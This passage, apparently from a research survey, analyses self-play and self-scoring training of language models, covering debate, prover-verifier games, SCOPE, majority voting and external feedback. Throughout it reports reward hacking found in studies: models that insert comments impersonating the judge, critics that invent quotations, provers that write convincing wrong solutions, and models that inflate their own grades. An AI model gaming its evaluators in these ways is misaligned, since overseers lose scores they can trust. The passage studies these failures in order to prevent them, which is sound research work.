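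The published experiments used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, which the researchers found very reliable. GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with the base model's on AlpacaEval. The base model wins, ties and loses equally often against itself, so the baseline win rate is about 33 per cent, not 50.

| Training method | Win rate, starting from the base model | Win rate, starting from the model trained on data |
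|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning on data | 40.9% | 40.9% (no further training) |
| Self-play without the quality score | 40.1% | 40.0% |
| Self-play with the quality score | 40.6% | 43.1% |

When training started from the base model, the three methods performed too similarly to rank. Self-play did well even without the quality score, apparently because a better reward model had removed most of the need for it. The quality score mattered more in the second experiment, where self-play without it slightly lowered the win rate. With the quality score, the win rate rose from 28.7 to 46.3 per cent on Vicuna, a set of conversational instructions, but performance fell on Koala, a set of typical chatbot queries. Because GPT-4o judged all these comparisons, any bias it shares with the training judges would look like improvement.

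A frozen copy of the starting model can also be the only judge, as in *SCOPE* (Kwan, Gema and colleagues, 2026). The proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes an open-ended task, and the solver searches for material and writes an answer. The judge reads the article, writes a list of criteria and grades the answer against them. The proposer's reward is highest when the solver satisfies half of the criteria on average. As safeguards, a length penalty reduces the reward for very long answers, and a data gate rejects tasks that are unrelated to the article or too vague about what they refer to.

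The researchers removed each safeguard in turn and trained Qwen3-8B, an open language model, for three rounds. A different language model graded the results on eight benchmarks.

| Version | Average benchmark score |
|---|---|
| Before self-play | 37.7 |
| Both safeguards | 43.1 |
| No data gate | 37.4 |
| No length penalty | 32.8 |

All three trained versions performed similarly for two rounds, and the damage appeared only in the third. Without the length penalty, the solver exploited the judge's preference for long answers. It eventually cut its reasoning short to leave more room for the answer, and training collapsed. Without the data gate, the proposer drifted towards generic tasks that ignored the article but still received middling grades, which earned the proposer a high reward. This is direct evidence for Premise 3, since the proposer shifted towards tasks that made the reward easy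 to collect. The full system was still improving when training stopped, but each role had received only 60 updates, so longer runs might expose other weaknesses.

### Debate, where the opponent helps the judge

In debate, two copies of a model argue before a judge, and each has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) trained Llama3-8B to debate questions about short stories. One copy defended the correct answer and the other a tempting wrong one. The judge, a version of GPT-4-Turbo trained on human verdicts, had access only to the story passages the debaters quoted. Each debater's reward was the judge's confidence in its side, computed without using the correct answer.

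As the debaters became better at winning, the judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points. The researchers also trained a "consultant", which argued without an opponent for an assigned answer that was wrong half the time. The judge initially sided with the consultant 36 per cent of the time. Training the consultant raised this to about 50 per cent but did not make the judge more accurate.

After training, the debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than before. The consultant used 70 per cent fewer quotes, though this trend was barely significant, and 98 per cent of the quoted material in its second speech had already appeared in its first. The researchers also showed the speeches to GPT-4o, which had played no part in training. Across stages of training, win rates under GPT-4o and the original judge had a correlation of 0.98 for debaters but only 0.51 for consultants. Reward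 hacking is therefore suspected in the consultant, which had no opponent and had probably learned tricks that worked mainly on the original judge.

Rebuttals contributed little to this result. The judge was right 77 per cent of the time in debates and 75 per cent of the time when it read arguments from two consultants who had not seen each other's. Most of the benefit came from having both sides to compare. Training was fairly light, with two rounds of about 7,500 preference pairs each, so the experiment provides little evidence about how accurate the judge would be under heavy optimisation.

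*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind experiment, applied more pressure. It used reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) to train a model similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash on competition-style mathematics problems. A generator writes a solution, and a critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, argues that the solution is wrong. A weaker, frozen model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then votes eight times. If six votes favour the generator, the generator receives a reward of 0.75 and the critic receives 0.25. The experiment used the correct answers only to measure accuracy, except in one comparison run that trained on them directly.

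Without a critic, the generator hacked the judge. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, and the judge's verdicts became less closely related to the truth. The generator learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge, and by 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained them. The judge's evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

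With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed informative for much longer, and accuracy held near its peak of 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic and 77.3 per cent for training on correct answers. Debate closed about 45 per cent of the gap between the last two. The comparison is not quite even, because debate used a quarter of the learning rate and spent only half of each batch on the generator's solutions. Slower training may have delayed some of the hacking, but both players had apparently stopped improving by about 40 per cent of the way through, and accuracy did not collapse afterwards.

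The critic could hack the judge too. In early runs without a word limit, it exploited the judge's preference for length by writing longer and longer critiques, and won on almost every problem. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this. The researchers believe that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless something restricts the players. When they weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its answers to fifty words, the critic often invented quotations from the solution and bluffed about errors. Letting the generator reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the generator's accuracy, although the generator also started writing in capital letters and making accusations.

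Kenton and colleagues also describe a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), in which the generator became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections. So a rise in the generator's accuracy does not show that the judge is safe from exploitation by the critic. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) tested models without any debate training and found that a critic helps only if it can tell right answers from wrong ones better than the judge can.

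### Retraining the judge on solutions that fooled it

The judges in these debates never changed. Anil and colleagues proposed an alternative, the prover–verifier game, in 2021. In the version that Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) describe in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, the judge learns from its mistakes. This judge, called the verifier, is a learned reward model. It is smaller than the prover, a large model from the GPT-4 family that solves school mathematics problems in two roles. In the helpful role, the prover is meant to write correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the sneaky role, wrong solutions that convince it.

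Each round begins by training a fresh verifier on correct and incorrect solutions from the original prover and the provers of earlier rounds, with known answers as labels. The prover then trains against this verifier. To compute the most successful reward, the system subtracts the average verifier score for the problem from each solution's score, and any solution at or below the average earns −1. A correct solution that scores 0.8 above the average earns 0.8 in the helpful role and −0.8 in the sneaky role. The signs are reversed for an incorrect solution.

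The sneaky prover repeatedly found wrong solutions that scored as well as the helpful prover's correct ones, but it generally needed more training steps in later rounds. Larger verifiers were harder to fool. Separate attackers trained for up to 8,000 steps found no exploit after the initial round against a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power, while a verifier with a thousandth remained exploitable until round 4. But a verifier as large as the prover did not become more robust over the rounds. The researchers suggest that the sneaky prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model similar to itself, which would support Premise 4, but they could not rule out poorly chosen training settings as the cause.

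Some of the sneaky prover's tricks seemed to work on people too. Over the rounds, contractors with 45 seconds per solution became less accurate at judging its solutions, though this result comes from a pilot study with design flaws. They became more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

In these games, known answers determined both the verifier's labels and the sign of the prover's reward, so the results do not show that a learned judge can work without outside information. Kirchner and colleagues also trained a prover that had no assigned role and was rewarded only with the verifier's score. The prover over-optimised that score, and they stopped each round once its accuracy had fallen below 20 per cent. Retraining the verifier on the resulting solutions generally delayed the next failure, and some verifiers eventually withstood all 8,000 steps. This agrees with Wolf and colleagues'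 finding that retraining works best when the reward model keeps its old data and the policy restarts each round.

Training for clarity also made the helpful prover less accurate than a prover trained only to get the right answer, whose solutions became largely unintelligible. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) separates the two aims by keeping the solver fixed and training a second model to rewrite its solutions so that they are easier to check. Training was stable and did not reduce accuracy.

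### A safety classifier as referee

Some language games don't need a learned reward model to decide the winner. In Adversarial Taboo, which Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) used in *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, one player tries to make the other say a secret word, and a simple text search determines who won. The paper notes that other games, including tests of a model's safety, need human judgements or a reward model.

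Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) built a safety game called Self-RedTeam in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*. One model rewrites requests as an attacker and answers them as a defender. A separate classifier, WildGuard, predicts whether the request is harmful, whether the answer is harmful and whether the answer is a refusal. Half of the original requests are harmless, and the attacker also wins if the defender refuses one of these. Without that rule, the defender could win by refusing everything.

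The paper proves that at equilibrium the defender gives a safe answer to every request, but "safe" here means safe according to the reward model. This is Premise 5 in practice, since a systematic error in the classifier would be part of the solution. The researchers therefore looked for improvements that did not depend on WildGuard:

- They trained another version with a classifier from a different family, Qwen3Guard. It did better than the original on 8 of 11 safety measures.
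- They used three automated attack methods, with other models judging the results. For the largest model tested, Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of one method fell from 21.8 to 10.8 per cent, and that of a multi-turn method fell from 76 to 66 per cent.
- They used four benchmarks with predefined labels and report improvement on all of them. Their results contain a small exception, as Llama-3.1-8B's refusal rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 97.1 to 95.8 per cent.

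Together these checks make it unlikely that the gains come mainly from fooling WildGuard, but they do not rule out mistakes that several safety classifiers share.

The safety reward left out conversational quality, which users care about. Qwen2.5-14B's win rate on AlpacaEval fell from 36.9 to 21.0 per cent after self-play, and mixing in ordinary conversational training brought it back up to 38.1 per cent. The win rate fell almost as far, to 22.5 per cent, for a defender trained on fixed attacks, but did not fall for a self-play version without private reasoning. Neither self-play alone nor a deceived classifier therefore caused the loss. Whether it counts as reward hacking depends on whether the true reward includes conversational quality.

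### Where hacking occurred

In the table below, "observed" means a player found a way to score well without doing the task well. "Suspected" means the evidence is indirect, and "none found" means measures outside the reward improved or held steady.

| Case | Reward hacking | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language Self-Play with OpenAssistant's reward model | Observed | Python answers to most queries |
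| SCOPE without one of its safeguards | Observed | Benchmark scores below the starting model's |
| Mathematics debate without word limits | Observed | Critic won almost every problem through length |
| Prover rewarded only by the verifier's score | Observed | Accuracy below 20 per cent |
| Further Language Self-Play without the quality score | Suspected | Win rate slipped from 40.9 to 40.0 per cent |
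| Consultant without an opponent | Suspected | Persuasiveness transferred poorly to a second judge |
| Language Self-Play with Skywork and the quality score | None found | Higher win rate, judged only by GPT-4o |
| SCOPE with both safeguards | None found | Higher scores on eight benchmarks |
| Story debate | None found | Judge became more accurate |
| Mathematics debate with word limits | None found | Accuracy held near its peak |
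| Self-RedTeam | None found | Safety gains under other judges |

These cases give little evidence that adding a second player is enough to make a learned judge easier to exploit. In both debate studies, the judge did better when the player had an opponent, and OpenAssistant's reward model also failed under ordinary training. The effect seems to depend on what the second player can do. A critic that attacks a given solution can give the judge information it lacks. But SCOPE's proposer could choose the tasks, and without the data gate it chose ones that the judge was bad at grading.

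## Cases in which the model judges its own answers

In some systems, the model that produces the answers also scores them. The risk in this arrangement predates language models. Arthur Samuel's 1959 draughts (checkers) program rated each position with a weighted sum of features, such as the difference in pieces. To learn, it looked several moves ahead and used the same formula to rate the positions it could reach. It then adjusted the weights to bring its rating of the current position closer to the one it found by looking ahead.

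Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto point out in their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* that nothing in Samuel's procedure tied the ratings to the result of the game. Samuel gave no reward for winning and treated final positions like any others. If the formula rated every position 5, looking ahead would also return 5, and the program would find no error to correct. As a precaution, Samuel gave the difference in pieces a large weight that training could not change, but the other weights could still have cancelled it out.

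Samuel saw the program get worse during long periods of self-play, and he got it improving again by setting its largest weight to zero. He thought the program had been stuck in a local optimum. Sutton and Barto suggest that its ratings may instead have become consistent with one another while having little to do with winning. The program still reached better-than-average play, so training does not necessarily find a useless solution just because one exists.

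Language models have scored their own answers in three main ways: by writing a grade, by comparing the answers with human text, and by taking a vote among them.

### Grading by prompt

*Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) used Llama 2 70B both to write answers and to judge them. The model first learned from about 4,800 examples based on human-written and human-ranked answers. In each later round, it wrote four answers to every new prompt and graded them from 0 to 5 against five criteria. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, then made the highest-graded answer to each prompt more probable relative to the lowest-graded one.

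The model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, rose from 9.9 to 20.4 per cent over three versions. The model also became a slightly better judge, agreeing with human rankings on 81.7 per cent of answer pairs, up from 78.7. But its answers became 2.3 times as long, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that this may have contributed to the higher win rate. The researchers also preferred the later versions when they compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model wrote them. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3 to 57.7 per cent.

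Yuan and colleagues trained the model for only two rounds on self-assigned grades, and used another model, Claude 2, to help decide when to stop each round. They left open whether reward hacking could occur. Later versions of the method addressed some of its weaknesses. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) added length control and trained the model's judging as well as its writing, which brought its judgements closer to GPT-4's. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) had the model judge individual reasoning steps, and its judging remained good from round to round.

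In Yuan and colleagues' method, a model gains nothing by giving all its answers higher grades, because training uses only the order of the grades. If every answer received a 5, the method would discard every pair as a tie, and training would stop without making the model worse.

This protection disappears if the grade itself is the reward. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B to do a task and then grade their own work. Each update adjusted the probability of both the answer and the grade. The quality of the answer limits an honest grade, but a model can always give itself a 1 and earn the maximum reward, however bad its answer is. Researchers call this kind of interference with the measurement of reward *wireheading*.

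The researchers compared three versions of the training, each lasting 500 rounds:

- In the first, the model's grade was its reward. On one-sentence news summaries, Llama's reward rose to about 0.95 while the measured quality of its summaries was about 0.05.
- In the second, the model gave no grade, and an outside measure of quality was the reward. Quality was about 0.20.
- In the third, the model graded itself but received the outside measure as its reward. Its grades for summaries exceeded their measured quality by about 0.55, compared with about 0.92 when the grades were the reward.

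The outside measure for summaries was word overlap with a reference summary. Even a good summary can score low on it, so the gap between the grade and this score exaggerates the inflation. The difference between 0.55 and 0.92 is better evidence, because the only change was whether the grade affected the reward. Inflation was much lower, at about 0.20, for classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Mistral answered 75 per cent of single-digit arithmetic problems correctly while still inflating its grades, so a model can learn a task and wirehead at the same time.

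Even without inflation, a model may rank its answers wrongly, and training on those rankings may then make it a worse judge. Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*. They define *self-reward fidelity* as how closely a model's grades for its own answers agree with those of a trusted judge, here GPT-5. They reversed some of Llama-3.1-8B's grades and ran three rounds of self-rewarding on safety questions. Answer quality, also judged by GPT-5, started at 89.9 per cent.

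| Initial fidelity | Change in answer quality after three rounds |
|---|---|
| 84.8% (no grades reversed) | +2.3 points |
| 80.6% | +0.3 points |
| 72.1% | −13.3 points |
| 17.0% | −78.3 points |

A drop of less than 13 points in fidelity turned a small gain into a large loss. The threshold varied with the model and task, so these figures are not a general safety margin.

Zhu and colleagues then repeated the runs with a frozen judge, to separate the harm done by wrong grades from the harm done by feedback between judging and answering. With an initial fidelity of 72.1 per cent, quality fell by 12.8 points after the first update when the judge changed with the policy, but by only 0.1 points when the judge was frozen. Almost all the damage therefore came from the feedback. This is direct evidence that sharing weights can be harmful, as Premise 4 suggests, although the damage came from a judge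 that worsened during training and not only from its initial mistakes.

The choice of prompts can also trigger a collapse. When training favoured questions that Llama-3.2-3B judged badly, its answer quality fell from 88.6 to 39.9 per cent. The researchers selected those questions, but in self-play where a proposer sets the tasks, the proposer might learn to select them.

### Human text as the standard

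Chen, Deng and colleagues (2024) took a different approach in *Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models*. Their method, SPIN, starts with a collection of prompts and human-written answers. For each prompt *x*, the previous version of the model writes an answer *y*′, and training teaches the new version to favour the human answer *y* over it. It does so by increasing

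$$\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y'\mid x)}$$

where π is the new version and π_old the previous one. Each logarithm acts as an implicit reward, calculated from the model's own probabilities instead of a written grade. If the human answer becomes twice as probable, its implicit reward is ln 2, or about 0.69. If the old model's answer becomes half as probable, its implicit reward is −0.69, and the difference is about 1.39.

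The human answers limit how far this process can drift. In Yuan and colleagues' method, the model's own text can win a comparison, so a grading error can train the next version to write worse answers, whereas in SPIN the human answer always wins. Once the model's answers have the same distribution as the human ones, the two sides of a comparison no longer differ in any consistent way that training could reinforce, and the updates cancel out on average. Chen and colleagues prove that the method's optimum is where the two distributions match. A model might copy superficial features of human writing before it matches the substance, but it would still be moving towards human text.

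SPIN has the same limit. Yuan and colleagues note that it needs a human answer for every prompt, and that the model stops improving when it reaches human performance.

### Majority vote

Majority voting rewards a model using only its own answers, without grades or human text. Suppose a model answers a mathematics question 16 times. Ten answers give the same wrong value, four give the right value, and two give other wrong values. Majority voting gives each of the ten a reward of 1 and the rest 0, so the average reward is 0.625. With correct marking, only the four right answers would earn 1, and the average would be 0.25. As in GRPO, the update favours answers with above-average rewards, which under majority voting are the ten wrong ones.

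| Answer | Number of answers | Difference from average, majority vote | Difference from average, correct marking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common wrong value | 10 | +0.375 | −0.25 |
| Right value | 4 | −0.625 | +0.75 |
| Other wrong values | 2 | −0.625 | −0.25 |

The vote makes the wrong value more probable and the right one less so, so the wrong majority will probably be larger next time. Once all 16 answers agree, learning on that question stops. A self-consistency reward has the same effect, because it gives the common wrong value 0.625 and the right value 0.25. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that training on majority votes drives the probability of the model's most likely answer towards 1, whether or not that answer is right.

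In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) tested majority voting as a reward for the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which answered each problem 32 times. At its peak, the training roughly doubled the model's average accuracy on three competition tests outside the training data. With two of the three training sets, the peak matched that of training on correct answers. The third set, DAPO, contains about 17,000 problems, many of them difficult. Accuracy with DAPO peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward from voting jumped.

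By step 1,200, the model was answering every problem with 1, along with incoherent text. Giving the same answer every time maximises a reward that measures only agreement, much as rating every position 5 would have done for Samuel's program. Qwen3-14B-Base, a larger model not specialised in mathematics, also collapsed on DAPO.

Shafayat and colleagues found several ways to avoid the collapse. Early stopping worked, but it required known answers for 1 per cent of the problems. Taking all the votes from the starting model and keeping those labels fixed made training much more stable and produced similar accuracy. This agrees with Zhu and colleagues' result for a frozen judge. Training on only the easiest third of the problems also prevented a collapse during three passes through the data. Agreement on these problems quickly reached about 90 per cent, so the model had little more reward to gain.

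A collapsed model may keep much of its ability. *Co-rewarding* (2025) found that after majority-vote training collapsed, models gave consistent wrong final answers, but their reasoning remained largely structured. They scored similarly on programming and general-knowledge tests before and after the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues saw incoherent text instead, so the same reward can evidently cause different kinds of damage.

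*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) combines majority voting with a proposer. The solver learns from the majority answer to each question, and the proposer gets the highest reward when about half of the solver's answers agree. Huang and colleagues report that Qwen3-8B-Base's average score on general reasoning tests rose by 3.81 points after three rounds. Over the same rounds, the share of majority labels that were correct fell from 79 to 63 per cent.

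R-Zero's labels became less accurate even though its test scores rose. The proposer's reward may help to explain the decline in label accuracy, because it favours questions on which the solver's answers are divided, and a majority is least reliable when it is narrow. Three rounds are too few to establish how long both trends could continue.

### When self-scoring helps

Self-scoring can improve a model that is usually more confident in right answers than in wrong ones. Suppose a model gives the right answer 60 per cent of the time on each of 70 questions out of 100. On each of the other 30, it gives the right answer 40 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer the rest of the time. If training makes the model always give its most common answer to each question, its average accuracy rises from 54 to 70 per cent. But if the right answer is the most common one on only 30 questions, the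 same training lowers accuracy from 46 to 30 per cent.

In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues call this process *sharpening*. Let *p* be the probability of the majority answer and β the strength of the KL penalty. In each round, the ideal update multiplies the answer's odds by a constant:

$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}}=e^{1/\beta}\,\frac{p}{1-p}$$

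In the example with 16 answers, *p* starts at 0.625. With β set to 1 for illustration, it rises to 0.82 after one ideal round, 0.92 after two and 0.97 after three. A real update produces only part of this increase. The researchers prove that the majority answer becomes certain if it never changes and its probability keeps rising.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems, one at a time, with a reward for confidence. In only 3 cases, training changed whether the model's most probable answer was right. In the other 22, it strengthened the answer the model already favoured, whether right or wrong.

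Sharpening explains the early gains better than the eventual collapse. If majority answers never changed, the model in the first example would level off at 70 per cent accuracy. Many majority answers must change from right to wrong before a model answers 1 to every question. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that when training keeps supplying new, difficult problems, a model can learn to give them all the same answer more easily than it can learn to solve them.

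He and colleagues found that Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable over 600 steps when it trained on 32 or 128 problems but hacked the reward when it trained on 512 or more. In one test, they chose 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. Training made the wrong answers more consistent, yet accuracy on other competition problems improved. The gains must therefore have come partly from general changes, such as greater confidence on problems where the model already favoured the right answer. With the full collection of about 17,000 problems, training collapsed after about 1,000 steps even with the most stable settings.

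The starting model matters too. In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) trained several models on 1,024 problems. Majority voting produced lasting gains only for models with extra mathematical pretraining. Qwen2.5-3B improved on science questions at first, then collapsed after 500 steps. Rewarding the model's certainty about each word led to collapse in every setting.

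The same researchers found that some models tolerate surprisingly many wrong labels. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science when up to 70 per cent of the training problems had their correct answers replaced with the model's own most common wrong answer. All the training labels were fixed, so the policy could not change them, and at least 30 per cent of them were correct. Together with the frozen-judge experiments, this suggests that wrong labels do much more harm when they change along with the model.

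Asking a model to check its answers can also work better than rewarding confidence. He et al. trained two Qwen3 models on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Each model wrote a solution and then, in response to a second prompt, marked it right or wrong. Around step 200, the marks became less accurate as the policy began to exploit them. Their accuracy later recovered, and the true reward rose throughout.

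He and colleagues classify this method as an external reward, but the model judged its own answers during training. The method probably worked because checking a calculation is much easier than finding one that reaches the target. The result supports the objection to Premise 4 that a model may recognise mistakes it would make. The method also depended on the model's ability to follow instructions. The smaller base model learned with only one of two checking prompts, while its instruction-tuned version learned with both.

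Newer methods are meant to make voting safer. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, describes TTRL-Guard, which is designed to intervene when correct answers start to disappear from the vote. The survey notes that such safeguards reduce the reinforcement of errors, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

### Where new information could come from

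A majority vote depends only on the model's answers, so it adds no information about the right answer. It can still make the information in those answers easier to use. Voting over 32 answers takes more computation than writing one, and training can teach the model to produce the winning answer directly. This explains how the model can improve without new data, but it also suggests that the improvement will run out.

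Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*, develop a broader version of this argument. They maintain that self-play can continue to improve a model only if its tasks, answers and feedback contain more *learnable information* in each round. Learnable information is structure that a model with limited size and computing time can discover and reuse. To define it, they look for the model *P* that gives the shortest total description of the data *X*:

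$$\min_P\;\Big\{|P|+\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\frac{1}{P(X)}\Big]\Big\}$$

The first term is the length of *P*'s description, and the second is the average length needed to describe the data once *P* is known. For the best *P*, the first term measures learnable information and the second measures what still looks random. A thousand copies of the same sum contain little of either, while a thousand coin tosses contain a lot of randomness but almost no structure to learn. A useful task lies between these extremes, and its value changes as the solver improves.

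This argument does not rule out progress in a closed system. Multiplying two large primes is easy but recovering them from the product is hard, so a proposer can set this problem and know the answer without being able to solve it. Liu and colleagues argue that such differences in difficulty can drive learning, but that long-term progress also requires the proposer and judge to improve with the solver, the model's capacity to grow, and the system to seek information from outside. They cite R-Zero among the systems whose performance peaked early and then declined.

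Liu and colleagues offer limited evidence. In a small experiment modelled on Absolute Zero, the amount of learnable information fluctuated sharply instead of rising, while the solver got worse and the proposer's tasks became repetitive. Absolute Zero runs Python to check its answers, so incorrect scoring is unlikely to explain these problems. If the result holds more widely, accurate scoring is not enough to keep self-play useful. Liu and colleagues also caution that their measure is new and that some learnable structure may have no value for the task.

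Kwan and colleagues applied the argument when they designed SCOPE. Like SPICE, which also draws its tasks from documents, SCOPE gives the proposer information that the solver lacks. The solver can learn from this difference only if the task depends on the document and the marking criteria include details that the task does not reveal. The document can supply new facts, but it does not stop the solver from exploiting the judge, as the run without a length penalty showed.

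## The argument for feedback from an external environment

In several of the failures described so far, including those in SCOPE and the mathematics debate experiment, policies learned to exploit a frozen judge. Supporters of feedback from an external environment therefore want a scorer that is correct as well as fixed, such as a program interpreter reporting what a program returned.

### What counts as grounding

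Grounding means making tasks, answers or scores depend on something outside the model that training cannot change. A system can ground its tasks without grounding its scores. For example, the proposers in SCOPE and SPICE both write each task from a document, but SCOPE still uses a language model to score the answers.

Under the definition, a score is grounded only if the same answer to the same task always gets the same score, regardless of how far training has progressed or which policy produced the answer. Majority voting fails this test because an answer's reward depends on how many of the policy's other answers agree with it. A reward model also fails if researchers retrain it on the policy's outputs, because its score for an answer can change between rounds.

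A frozen reward model satisfies the definition, so the definition alone does not explain why an interpreter should be safer. An interpreter determines what a program returns, whereas a reward model predicts whether an answer is good. The argument for external feedback therefore also requires the verdict to be right by construction within some domain. Whether a source of feedback meets this condition depends on the question it is used to settle.

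| Source of the score | Can training change the verdict? | What it settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules of Go | No | Who won this game | Whether the winner would beat other opponents |
| Python interpreter | No, unless the program can tamper with the checker | What this program returns for this input | Whether the program does what its user wants |
| Lean | No | Whether this proof establishes this formal statement | Whether the statement means what its author intended |
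| Frozen neural simulator | No | What the simulator predicts | What would really happen |
| Frozen language-model judge that can run code | No | What the code returned | Whether the judge ran the right code and drew the right conclusion |

The rules of Go define what winning is, so the result they give for a finished game cannot be wrong. Python likewise determines what a program returns. Lean's core is a small program that checks whether each step of a proof follows from the rules of logic, so it could accept a false result only if Lean itself had a bug or an assumption were inconsistent. Errors are more likely in the formal statement being proved. For natural numbers in Lean, 2 − 3 equals 0, so a formula copied from a textbook can mean something different there. Lean may then correctly accept a proof of an unintended claim.

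### Neural simulators and judges that run code

A neural simulator is a network that predicts what will happen after an action. In *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024) consider such simulators a promising source of training tasks, and mention the video models Genie and Sora. They suggest combining the simulators with learned reward models to create far more tasks than current systems offer.

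A learned simulator could bring back reward hacking. A plan's reward in the simulator is its real reward plus an error, so training can favour a plan because its error is high, as it does with a reward model. Suppose a simulated warehouse robot can carry a box around a shelf or try to carry it straight through. If the simulator's training data contains few collisions from that angle, it may predict that the box passes through, and the impossible route will then earn more reward than any real one.

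Longer plans give a simulator more chances to make an error. If it is right 99 per cent of the time at each step and its errors are independent, the chance that it makes no error in 100 steps is 0.99^100, or about 37 per cent. Many of these errors would be harmless in ordinary use, but training steers the policy towards the ones that raise its reward.

Freezing the simulator leaves its errors in place. Retraining it on the policy's experience can correct them, but also lets the policy influence its own future scores, as in Gauthier and colleagues' analysis of reward models. One advantage of a simulator over a reward model is that its designers can check a prediction by trying the action and recording what happens, without needing a person's opinion of the result.

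The problem arises when designers use a score from one world as evidence about another. Hand-written physics engines can cause it too, since they also model real robots imperfectly. It does not arise when the goal is to play well inside a neural simulator's world, because the simulator defines what happens there, much as the rules define Go.

A language-model judge that can run code is only partly grounded. Running the code gives it a correct result, but it uses learned judgment to choose what to run and what grade the result deserves. A designer could test whether the grade is grounded by keeping the code's result fixed and changing only the wording of the solution. If the grade can change, the policy can still gain by persuasion. The comments that impersonated the judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiment could work on this kind of judge too. The grade is fully grounded only if the tests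 are fixed in advance and a fixed rule turns their results into a score.

### From a correct verdict to more skill

The argument for external feedback has three premises and a conclusion:

1. For a given task and answer, the environment's verdict does not depend on the policy.
2. Training cannot shift the verdict.
3. Within the environment's domain, the verdict is right by construction.
4. A higher score therefore means more skill.

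If the third premise holds, ε is zero throughout the domain. The part of the update that rewards errors disappears, and a proposer that chooses tasks freely has no misjudged ones to find. The first two premises ensure that this remains true as training continues. A KL penalty also becomes less important, because the policy can move far from its starting point without reaching outputs that score well by mistake.

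However, the conclusion is stronger than the premises justify. The premises support only the claim that the score correctly measures what the environment checks, and the designer may want more than that. For example, a program can pass every test and still be unreadable. If the designer also wanted readable code, the tests correctly measure only part of the true reward, like the cleaning robot's reward for the attic.

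Self-play adds another complication because the tasks change along with the policy. In a two-player game that scores a win as 1 and a loss as −1, a program playing itself always averages 0, however strong it becomes. Its score shows progress only against fixed opponents. The average score in task-setting self-play can likewise change because the tasks became harder or easier. A higher score on a fixed set of tasks is better evidence that the policy has improved, though only at those tasks and as the environment measures them.

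### AlphaZero

The usual example for the argument is AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017 that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started with the rules and no human games, and its reward was the result of each game.

AlphaZero did use a learned judge. Part of its neural network estimated who would win from a given position, and the program used these estimates to choose moves. But training adjusted each estimate towards the actual result of the game. If the network had always predicted a win for the side about to move, roughly half of its predictions would have been wrong, and training would have corrected them. This correction from an outside result is the important feature of AlphaZero, and Samuel's draughts program had no such check on its ratings.

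Training on correct results did not guarantee skill against every opponent. Hughes and colleagues mention later work in which researchers searched for strategies that beat reimplementations of AlphaZero and found ones that were simple enough for amateurs to learn. The rules had scored every training game correctly, so a faulty reward cannot explain the weakness. Self-play had probably given the programs too little practice against such strategies.

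### What Hughes and colleagues argue

*Absolute Zero*, the paper that did most to apply the argument to language models, states that environmental feedback "helps prevent issues such as hacking with neural reward models". It cites Hughes and colleagues in support, but they do not make this claim.

Their subject is *open-endedness*, a system's ability to keep producing things that are both new and learnable to an observer. Let ℓ(*t*, *T*) be the observer's error in predicting the system's *T*th product after seeing the first *t*. The system is novel if, however much the observer has seen, there are always later products that are harder to predict. It is learnable if seeing more of the earlier products always makes a given later one easier to predict:

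$$\ell(t',T) < \ell(t,T)\quad\text{for all } t<t'<T$$

where both sides are averages over any randomness. A television that shows random noise soon stops being novel, because the observer learns that it is noise and has nothing further to discover. One that keeps switching to unrelated channels is novel but not learnable. Nothing in this definition requires an external environment or a correct score, so a system with a learned judge could qualify.

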